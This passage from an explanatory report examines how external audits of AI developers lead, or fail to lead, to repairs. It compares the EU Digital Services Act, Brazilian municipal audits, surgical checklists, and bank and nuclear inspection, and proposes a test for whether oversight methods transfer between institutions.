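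They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. If Larkfield announced a month after the audit that it had "strengthened cyber protections", that would not count. An announcement that it now screens whole conversations because of the auditor's finding would probably count.

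Of the 179 significant findings, 154 (86%) had no such response. OpenAI gave an example of a good response in September 2025, when it disclosed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found two security holes in its ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

Companies may have left fewer or more than 86% of the faults unrepaired. A company may repair a fault quietly because it doesn't want to help attackers, admit liability or give a critic credit. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The study would also miss successes where evaluators told a company about a fault privately and didn't publish it once the company had repaired it. Some findings may have been wrong, and the most recent were only about three months old when the study came out. On the other hand, some of the 25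 responses may not have fixed the fault, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

The study is much stronger evidence about accountability. In most cases an outsider can't find out whether the company did anything, so the hospital group can't tell a developer that repairs faults quietly from one that ignores them. A company could meet this definition with a few sentences on its website, although Casper has long argued for giving outside auditors more access and might be expected to favour a strict one.

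Governments did little more with the findings. Casper and colleagues found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some uptake in policy, and only one case involved binding action. This is partly because the bodies with the most expertise often have no power to enforce changes. The UK AI Security Institute publishes its evaluations, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that it has no authority to act on what it finds.

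### What happens in other industries

Casper and colleagues also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal rules modelled on these fields could make AI companies respond more consistently. The rules would cover access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American regulators provide examples of such rules.

| Field | What can follow an adverse finding |
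|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a recall if the company won't recall unsafe food itself |
| Drugs | The manufacturer has 15 working days to answer an inspector's objections before the FDA decides whether to send a formal warning |
| Nuclear energy | The operator has to explain the cause of a violation, the repair and the date of full compliance, usually within 30 days |
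| Aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order airlines to make a repair by a set date, or ground the aircraft |
| Company accounts | The PCAOB can fine or ban an audit firm |

A duty to respond to an investigator's recommendations can achieve a good deal even when the investigator has no power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, can't order anyone to make changes. But the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, and by the Board's own count, more than 80% of its recommendations lead to acceptable action. The Board has unusual advantages that the UK AI Security Institute lacks, since the Board's reports follow widely publicised crashes and the FAA can turn its advice into binding orders.

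*Certified Safe* (2024) sketches an AI agency with powers like those of the FDA and FAA. The agency could suspend or revoke a model's certification after an inspection. This would work for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. The FDA and FAA also know fairly well what a safe product looks like, and they still fail. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

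### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

Of the current schemes for technology companies, the DSA's audits come closest to covering every step from finding to sanction. A platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an independent audit every year at its own expense, according to Google's own report under the scheme (2025). ChatGPT joined the list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*), which include having ChatGPT audited.

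For each legal obligation, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or declines to give one. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor has to recommend specific measures, and the platform has a month to adopt an "audit implementation report" saying how it will carry them out. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it has to justify this and describe what it will do instead. It publishes both the audit report and the implementation report. The European Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law.

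Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the results of the first two rounds.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with published audits | 19 | 21 |
| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms seem to have improved, but the percentages may be misleading. They come from KPMG (2026), and KPMG is one of the auditors. They also add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out the obligations on which an auditor gave no conclusion. If so, the figures would improve when an auditor gave a negative conclusion on an obligation one year and none the next, even if the platform hadn't changed.

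The first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in 2024 to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to elections or public health. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X refused to carry out the recommendations, partly because the European Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X then hired a new auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on obligations under investigation.

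BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook on this ground. But the Commission may hold such evidence in almost any investigation, and Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to skip the obligations being investigated. The practice leaves the public without an independent opinion on the obligations that regulators think a platform is most likely to be breaking.

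The duty to answer has not always led to repairs either. Pornhub has again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, which it says would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub did have to defend its decision in public, however, whereas the developers in the Belfer study did not.

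### Whether regulators use the audits

According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the European Commission and national regulators went through the first round of risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks. There is much less evidence that audits have led to penalties.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One breach concerned the public archive of advertisements that every large platform has to keep. X's search tool took at least three minutes and 20 seconds to produce any result, even an empty one, and a French study found only 58% of a sample of 250 advertisements in the archive. According to *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission based its decision on X's answers to its questions, independent studies, interviews with experts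 and its own tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records X's argument that independent auditors had recently found its archive compliant, but the Commission still found a breach. The outside researchers had discovered the problem without special access, using only a sample of advertisements that people had actually seen.

Larger fines followed in 2026. In May the Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million, drawing on the company's own risk assessment, submissions from third parties and customs data, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026). In July it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks and gave the company until 20 October to submit a plan for correcting this, as Corder (2026) reports in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*.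 AliExpress's auditor had declined to give an opinion on those duties in the first round of audits.

So the DSA has a real sanction, but the Commission seems to impose it mostly through its own investigations. The audits might still help by making platforms correct smaller faults before anyone investigates. The fall in negative audit conclusions is consistent with that, but nobody has compared audited platforms with similar ones that had no audit.

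### Mayors and local radio in Brazil

When no regulator acts on a report, its effect depends on who else reads it. Brazil provides the best evidence on this. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It published the findings online and sent them to the media.

The lottery determined which reports came out before the municipal elections of October 2004 and which came out afterwards. This let Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compare mayors with equally bad reports, only some of whom faced voters who could have read them. When a report recorded two corrupt violations, publishing it before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points.

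The effect was larger, about 11 points, where a local radio station could spread the news. Mayors with clean reports did better in places with a radio station, so voters seem to have rewarded honesty as well as punishing corruption. Radio stations were not assigned at random, and towns that have one may differ in other ways, so this part of the result is less certain than the effect of publication.

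Brazilian voters could act on what they heard by voting officials out. A patient who reads that Larkfield's model has a fault can't remove Larkfield's chief executive and may not be able to choose a different hospital. The hospital group can cancel its contract, and an insurer can raise the premium, so a report written for them may do more good than one written for the public.

In Brazil, too, elections explained only part of the audits' effect. In a later study, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action about 20% more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of penalties other than losing an election. Publicizing audit findings seems to work best when prosecutors might also act on them.

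### Comfort instead of control

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, makes the best-known case against relying on audits. It is about Britain, where auditing had spread in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

The argument is that an auditor can't watch all of an organisation's work, so the auditor checks the organisation's systems for monitoring itself. The organisation responds by building systems that are easy to check, with plenty of records. The auditor confirms that these systems exist, and readers of the audit are reassured about the work itself, which nobody has examined. When a scandal then occurs, people usually ask for more auditing without asking whether the earlier audits achieved anything.

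Power described two ways this can harm an organisation. Its managers may set up a separate office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may influence the work so much that staff neglect whatever the auditors don't measure. Larkfield's safety committee, which keeps careful minutes and has never stopped a release, is an example of the first.

The early DSA audits fit this description closely. EY examined how YouTube scored its risks and whether its documents matched its public statements, but declined to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". These systems choose the videos people see and cause much of the worry about YouTube.

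Audits have changed behaviour in careful experiments, which is the best reply to the concern that they become rituals. They reduced theft from village road projects in Indonesia, and pollution fell in Gujarat when auditors had reasons to report honestly. Power's book explains how an audit can become a ritual, but it has no comparison group, so it can't establish how often this happens or whether the organisations would have behaved worse without auditors.

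This reply is convincing for roads and factories but weaker for AI, because nobody can measure a model's safety as engineers measured the gravel and the smoke. Auditors can still test whether a control works, rather than only check that it exists. Larkfield's auditor could send a harmless imitation of an attack through the company's monitoring system and see whether anyone notices. A failure would be hard to dismiss, even without an agreed standard for the whole model.

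### Confidential reports

Publishing findings lets outsiders act on them, but it can deter companies from voluntary audits. Some agreements therefore include an exit clause that lets the developer stop publication. GovAI points out that the public may then learn only that a review took place.

A common compromise is to give the full report to someone with authority and publish only part of it. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes sending all findings to the company and the public oversight body. A business that uses the model would receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets, and anonymised lessons from many evaluations would circulate more widely. For example, the hospital group would learn about a fault that affects its patients, but not how Larkfield trained the model.

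In American accounting, when PCAOB inspectors criticise an audit firm's system of quality control, that part of their report stays confidential for 12 months. The PCAOB then publishes it unless the firm has corrected the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction, which gives the firm a reason to fix it. A year would be too long for a frontier model, which may be obsolete by then, but the same rule could work with a limit of 60 or 90 days.

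The rule depends on a regulator that can force firms to take part. If Larkfield could refuse the audit, the prospect of a confidential report to an agency that could fine it might deter the company almost as much as publication would. A voluntary scheme could reduce that deterrent by promising lower penalties to companies that disclose a fault and repair it quickly.

Some evaluators will report to a company's board instead, as Transluce will to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors can order a repair the same day, which few regulators can. They also have some legal reason to do so, because a written warning they ignored would be useful evidence against them in a later lawsuit. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for neglecting safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. But directors may care more about the share price than about people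 who never bought the product, and they can keep both the fault and its repair secret.

Secrecy can also go further than its purpose requires. The European Commission once refused to release a platform's risk assessment, partly, it said, to protect an audit still in progress, and the European Ombudsman was not convinced. Regulators could at least publish the number of faults found and repaired. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a notice that Larkfield's auditor had reported 12 serious faults and that the company had repaired nine by the deadline, but the hospital group would know to ask about the other three.

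## Why an oversight method works in one institution and fails in another

Most proposals for overseeing AI companies borrow from an older field, such as banking, accounting or nuclear power. People usually copy the visible parts of a method, such as a checklist, a visit or a published report. But the method may have worked partly because of conditions nobody wrote down, such as a manager who wanted it to succeed or a prosecutor who read the reports.

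One example is the doctor Peter Pronovost's programme in Michigan to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that intensive care staff insert into patients' veins. In 108 intensive care units, the average fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months. Pronovost's checklist became famous, but as The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* points out, it was only one part of the programme. A hospital that copies only the checklist misses the other parts. In Michigan, staff also received training, a cart stocked with the right supplies and regular figures on their own infection rates, and colleagues stopped anyone who skipped a step, except in emergencies.

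### Copying the form without the function

In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013) describe how governments copy the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and how that form then hides that the copies don't work. They call this "isomorphic mimicry" ("isomorphic" means "having the same shape"). In a book chapter with the same main title, they write that how an institution looks then takes the place of what it does.

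In aid to developing countries, donors and recipient governments can both gain from the appearance of progress. A donor can report that it helped set up an anti-corruption agency, and the government can apply for the next grant. The same could happen in AI oversight if a regulator needs to have an audit scheme, a company needs a certificate, and neither needs the audit to find anything.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews also warn in *Capability Traps?* about "premature load bearing", in which unrealistic demands weaken a new institution before it has time to develop. Suppose a government tells five inspectors to audit 200 hospital AI systems a year. Each inspector must audit 40 systems, with five or six working days per system. They can meet the target only by checking paperwork, and after a few years they may not know how to check anything else.

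Copying another institution's form of oversight is not always a mistake, since a new agency has to start somewhere. At first, a copy that isn't working looks much like one that needs more time. To tell them apart, it helps to count what the agency has done, such as the repairs it has ordered, instead of comparing its rules with the original's.

Legal scholars have had a similar argument since the 1970s. In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) argued that lawmakers mostly borrow laws from other societies, contrary to the common view that a society's laws grow out of that society. Pierre Legrand replied in 1997 that legal transplants are impossible, because a rule consists of its words and the meaning that a particular legal culture gives them, and only the words can cross a border. For example, two countries may both require an "independent" auditor, but in one the word may mean an auditor with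 no financial ties to the company, and in the other it may mean anyone with a licence.

Watson thought that he and Legrand were partly using "transplant" in different senses, which seems right. Watson was explaining where rules come from, and it is hard to deny that countries borrow many of them. Legrand argued that a borrowed rule is no longer the same rule. Someone who wants to move an audit method to another organisation needs to know whether it will correct as many faults there, and neither theory can predict that.

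### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can apply the results of an experiment to a different population. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment affects each age group, and the researchers want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. In symbols:

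P∗(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P∗(z)

Applied to audits, x is the audit, y is the correction of a fault, and z is a condition that affects how well audits work. The "do" means somebody introduces the audit, as in an experiment, rather than studying places that already had one. P refers to the original institution and P∗ to the host, and Σ adds up the results for every value of z. The expected correction rate in the host is the average of the rates under each condition, weighted by how common that condition is there.

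Suppose auditors do the same work in two sectors, and companies correct 60% of faults after an audit if a regulator enforces the findings, but 10% if no regulator does. If 90% of sites in the first sector have an enforcing regulator, the expected correction rate there is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%. If only 20% of sites in the second sector have one, the expected rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%.

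Companies would have corrected some of these faults without an audit. To find out how much the audits add, an analyst must do the same calculation for unaudited sites and subtract the result. If unaudited sites correct 10% of faults in the sector with an enforcing regulator and 5% in the sector without one, the audits add 45.5 percentage points in the first sector and 14 in the second.

The formula fails if the two institutions differ in some other way that affects the result. If the host's auditors don't understand the systems they examine, the 60% figure won't hold even where a regulator enforces the findings. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of conditions "S-admissible" if, once researchers account for them, no remaining difference between the two populations affects the treatment's outcome. Statistics alone can't establish that a set is S-admissible, so somebody who knows both institutions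 has to judge where they differ.

Measuring a stand-in for the real condition can also give the wrong answer. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers have recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. A New Yorker may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same skills, and so respond differently to the treatment. With audits, "has a regulator" can be a misleading stand-in for "has a regulator that enforces". Isomorphic mimicry makes the two easy to confuse, because the copy is also called a regulator. If every site in the host has a regulator but only 20% have one that enforces anything, an analyst who doesn't check for enforcement will predict a correction rate of 60% when the true rate is 20%.

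The audits may also change the condition. A government might cut the regulator's budget because auditors now seem to be doing its job. If the share of sites with an enforcing regulator then fell from 90% to 50%, the correction rate would be 35% instead of 55%. The weights therefore have to describe the host after the audits begin. If every original site had an enforcing regulator, nobody has measured the correction rate without one, so the formula's 10% figure would be missing.

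### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room, and confirms details aloud, such as the patient's identity and whether someone has given antibiotics. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared patients treated before and after its introduction.

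From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist.

| Measure | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
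| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Chance could explain both small falls in Ontario. Toronto General was one of the original eight hospitals, so the difference can't simply be that the method doesn't suit Ontario.

In an editorial quoted by The Incidental Economist, Lucian Leape argued that the Ontario hospitals probably did not use the checklist, despite reporting 98% compliance. He reasoned that when a form is compulsory, the person responsible for it will make sure every box is ticked. Of the hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, 90% had left a standard version unchanged, which Leape took as a sign that staff had not worked together to adapt it.

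The eight hospitals had help beyond the checklist. Each had a local project leader, managers who supported the project, and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. Haynes and colleagues told each project leader where the hospital's care fell short, helped with training and visited every site. Gawande writes in *When checklists work and when they don't* that Ontario's programme included no team training, no local adaptation and no tracking of whether staff used the checklist.

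Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, also objects that the Ontario study was too small and ended too soon. The study could have missed a modest benefit, since its data fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. But they don't fit the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. Either the checklist did much less in Ontario, at least in the first three months, or the original study overestimated the benefit.

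Ontario's hospitals may also have had less harm to prevent. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that patients there did about as well before the checklist as patients in earlier studies had done after it. The original study offers some support for this, because the fall in deaths at its four high-income hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could have been due to chance. But complications at those hospitals also fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

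The original study had no control group, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were counting complications. At one hospital, teams completed all six tracked safety steps in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication within the team may have helped, but so may the researchers' attention. However, Haynes and colleagues found that the overall result did not depend on whether an observer was in the room.

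Other studies make Leape's explanation the most convincing. After the checklist became compulsory in British hospitals, almost all of them reported using it, but according to Gawande, observers saw staff complete its critical elements in only 9% of cases. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 operations in one operating room with the patients' records. The staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as done, but the video showed them doing 47%. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, an observer at a hospital in a low-income country watched a nurse fill in the form during an operation while speaking to almost nobody.

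Larger programmes have worked when hospitals had more support. The US Veterans Administration trained surgical teams at 74 hospitals, where deaths fell by 18% compared with other hospitals, according to Gawande. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* cites a programme in South Carolina that reduced deaths by 22%. Scotland had champions at every hospital and monitored progress for years. A study summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* links the checklist there to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths, though the checklist was part of a wider safety campaign that may account for some of the fall.

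### Showing doctors how they compare

In medicine, "audit and feedback" means measuring how closely health workers follow a professional standard and then telling them the result. It is the best-tested kind of audit. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the latest version of a long-running review, covers 292 randomised trials, most of them about prescribing or ordering tests.

In the 177 trials that allowed a comparison with no audit, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so in about a quarter of cases the audit made no difference or made things slightly worse. When larger trials were given more weight, the average improvement was 6.2 points, with a margin of error from 4.1 to 8.2. If doctors followed a guideline for 60 patients in 100, they would follow it for about 66 after an average audit.

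The effects tended to be larger in trials where:

- doctors had more room to improve
- the figures were about the individual doctor, not a whole team
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark, not the average
- a respected colleague the doctor already knew was involved
- the doctor could discuss the results and received a specific plan for improving

Most of these patterns come from comparing different trials, which may also have differed in other ways. Trials that directly compared two versions support showing doctors how they compare with their peers and helping them focus on the most important problems. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. Only 9% of the trials took place in low- or middle-income countries, so the average effect is an unreliable guide to what would happen there.

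These audits are milder than most proposals for AI. They carry no threat of a fine, and the doctor who receives the report can usually change the practice the next morning. At Larkfield, the nearest equivalent would be an internal audit that tells each engineering team how its safety tests compare with the best team's. An outside auditor could copy the specific plan for improvement, but using a respected colleague would be a problem, because a third-party auditor with close ties to the people being audited has a conflict of interest.

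A method this well tested can still disappear if nobody pays for it. Australia's National Prescribing Service used to give general practitioners feedback on a large scale, and EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026) describes the gap left when its feedback programmes closed. The trials had measured the effect of feedback when it was delivered, but delivering it depended on an organisation with staff, data and a budget.

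### Municipal audits in Brazil and Puerto Rico

Brazil and Puerto Rico both audit local governments and publish the results, but the audits have had different long-term effects. Brazil picks municipalities by lottery and sends 10 to 15 well-paid auditors, hired through a competitive exam, to each one for a week or two. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities on their first audit with others that had been audited before, and found that the audits reduced later corruption by about 8%.

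Using a model of mayors' behaviour, Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the reduction in corruption to fear of legal penalties. They also found that where local media could carry the news, each additional neighbouring municipality audited reduced corruption by a further 7.5%. Mayors seem to have learned from their neighbours that the risk of legal penalties was real.

Puerto Rico has routinely audited its municipalities since the 1950s, on a schedule that produces some reports before an election and others after it. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016), in *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, found considerably less corruption where the report came out before the election. An earlier draft put the reduction at about two-thirds. But the next audits of those municipalities found no less corruption than in the others, even though their mayors had been re-elected more often.

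An earlier paper, *The Dynamic Effects of Information on Political Corruption* (2011), suggests why. Voters can't see what a mayor does, so they judge the mayor by the audit report. A mayor who behaves well while the auditors are due earns a good reputation, and can then get away with stealing more in the next term. The audits helped voters choose mayors who respond to pressure, but didn't help them choose honest ones.

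The two-thirds and the 8% are not comparable, because the first is the immediate effect of a well-timed report and the second is the lasting effect of having been audited at all. It is fairer to compare lasting effects, which Brazil had and Puerto Rico apparently did not. Avis and colleagues stress that Brazilian mayors couldn't predict an audit, because the lottery was random. Legal penalties may matter as much, but the two places differ in too many other ways for a comparison to separate these explanations. The effect on neighbours also differs. Later research on Puerto Rico found that reported corruption was 30% higher in municipalities where two-thirds of the neighbouring municipalities had a timely audit.

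An audit can also work on some people in an institution and not on others. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* found that the same Brazilian audits removed corrupt politicians but did little about corrupt officials, although the law provides severe penalties for both. At an AI company, a fine that worries the chief executive may not change what an engineering manager does before a deadline.

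### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Dario Amodei compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Joseph Bak-Coleman prefers the example of resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. The outsider's presence on site is the visible part of both methods, but the law provides most of what makes that presence useful.

An American nuclear operator must give resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, subject to safety and security rules. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI something close to this, but OpenAI could decide two months later to offer less, which a nuclear operator can't do.

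Examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question people under oath. When they find an unsafe practice, their agency can fine the bank and order it to stop. A bank that gives its regulator a confidential legal document keeps the right to withhold it from everyone else. An AI company that shows the same kind of document to a private evaluator may lose that right, so its lawyers have good reason to refuse.

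Bank examiners, like nuclear inspectors, are public employees, and the company under inspection doesn't set their pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, normally rotates the lead examiner at a large bank after five years, while nuclear inspectors have a seven-year limit. A senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for the bank they examined.

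Even with these protections, some inspectors have become too close to the companies they watch. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim reported that its supervisors deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency knew in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices at Wells Fargo, but the agency did not fine the bank over fake customer accounts until 2016. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, and the Commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the delay.

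These cases became known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how common capture is. More systematic studies have found mixed evidence of it. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared state and federal examiners, who by rule take turns inspecting the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often, so who does the inspecting matters a great deal. But the researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. In another study, several of the same researchers found that more bank regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks value expertise more than past favours.

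None of this research compares examiners stationed at a company with examiners who only visit, so it can't show whether being stationed there causes capture. But legal powers, public pay and rotation did not prevent capture in banking or nuclear power, and embedded AI evaluators have less protection against it. Bank examiners' reports are confidential by law, whereas METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, so outsiders have at least some chance of noticing if METR becomes too lenient.

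### A transfer test

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers readily list threats to a result but seldom state the assumptions that would justify applying it elsewhere. A transfer test should make those assumptions explicit by checking, for each condition that helped the method work, whether the host institution has it and, if not, what could replace it. The table applies the test to bank-style resident examination at frontier AI companies.

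| Condition in banking | Do AI companies have it in December 2026? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The bank can't refuse or dismiss examiners | No, they admit evaluators by agreement | A contract lasting several years that the company can't end because of a bad report |
| Examiners can see all the bank's affairs | Partly, and it varies by company | A public list of the requests the company refused |
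| Misleading an examiner is a crime | Partly, since some state laws fine companies for false statements | Signed records held by an outsider, and random sampling |
| The bank doesn't set examiners' pay | At some evaluators, such as METR, but not at Accenture | A pooled fund with independent managers |
| Examiners rotate and can't move straight to the bank | No general rule | Rotating individual staff, and removing anyone discussing a job with the company |
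| Examiners apply detailed rules, such as minimum capital | No | Written safety promises that are specific enough to break |
| The regulator can order changes | No, evaluators can only report | A board committee that has to answer by a deadline, or customer contracts that suspend use |
| A large body of trained examiners exists | No | A narrower scope, until more people have the skills |

The answers should describe what the host does, not what its rules provide for. If the question is only whether a regulator exists, the answer can be yes even when the agency exists mostly on paper. It is much harder to answer by describing the formal structure if the question is how many repairs the regulator ordered last year and how many the companies carried out.

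An oversight method can sometimes still transfer to an institution that lacks a condition it needs and has no good substitute. People should then base their expectations on results from original sites that also lacked the condition, such as the 10% correction rate found without an enforcing regulator. If nobody has studied such sites, people can only guess how well the method will work.

The substitutes are also partly guesses. A board committee may respond to a report as reliably as a regulator would, or it may do nothing with it. If a government is introducing audits gradually anyway, it could choose by lottery which organisations go first, as Brazil did with its municipalities. Comparing the first group with those still waiting would show how well audits work in the host, so no one would have to assume that it resembles a bank.

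## Applying AI audits to different kinds of organisation

Most proposals for AI audits are designed for a company that trains its own models, runs them on computers it controls, and has managers who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of such companies to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Most organisations that use AI are set up differently. A hospital rents a model, a drug company lets each division run its own projects, and a spy agency can't publish what its inspectors find. Applying the transfer test to each means asking which of the five conditions is missing and what might replace it.

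### Firms that buy their AI from someone else

The hospital group has connected Larkfield's model to its patient records and to the screens its nurses read. An auditor working for the hospital can inspect all of this but can't look inside the model, which belongs to Larkfield, so the audit doesn't meet the access condition.

The auditor still has plenty to examine, because many faults arise where the parts join. Suppose the software sends the model the right record 98% of the time, the model then gives a sound answer 95% of the time, and the nurse reads that answer correctly 90% of the time. Everything goes right in 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%, of cases. An audit of the model alone would have reported 95%. (The true figure would be higher if nurses caught some of the model's mistakes.)

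Checks of this kind are compulsory in aerospace, where they are known as system integration audits. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for equivalents in AI in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated integration as central to an audit. Some of these audits examine the links between parts of one system, such as the hospital's records and the model. Others examine how a system fits the people and workplace around it, or what happens when one AI system feeds another.

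The review, published in August 2026, found that nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or sketch an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Over half name no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only about a quarter discuss involving outside suppliers.

If no auditor is named, it is unclear who is responsible for the conclusion. The people who built the system often help to examine it because they have access to it. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of these exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits. However, they searched databases in November 2024 and covered mainly academic work in English. Companies rarely publish their internal audits in journals, so actual practice could be better or worse than the review suggests.

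A few of the documents describe real audits. In one, a radiologist and a data scientist together read every case in which an AI tool had failed. This requires access to the scans and the tool's answers, but not to the model's weights. In another, outside researchers examined a single product of the hiring platform Pymetrics, partly because they could not access its other tools.

A contract can give the auditor some of the information it can't otherwise see. The hospital could require Larkfield to give notice before it changes the model, share its own audit reports and answer the hospital auditor's questions. Small customers will struggle to get such terms. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo's only recourse was an online form. Governments have more bargaining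 power, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they write audit requirements into their purchasing rules.

### Companies whose divisions run themselves

A board that agrees to an audit may not be able to speak for every part of the company. AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 staff, published principles for ethical AI in November 2020 and let each business area decide how to apply them. A year later it hired a professional services firm to audit the results. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people.

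The auditors examined governance across the company and some projects in depth. They worked mainly from interviews and documents. They ran no technical tests on any model, and one employee wondered what the audit had to do with AI.

Participation was the weak condition at AstraZeneca. The company had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business areas to choose projects for them. A business area with something to hide could have offered its best project, although Mökander and Floridi don't report that any did. Some managers also doubted that the rules applied to them. One said that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical methods.

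AstraZeneca dealt with this objection sensibly, by listing examples instead of trying to define AI. Its rules covered software that automatically assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial, but not routine statistical tests. Even so, when the auditors arrived, parts of the company had not heard of the document setting out the rules.

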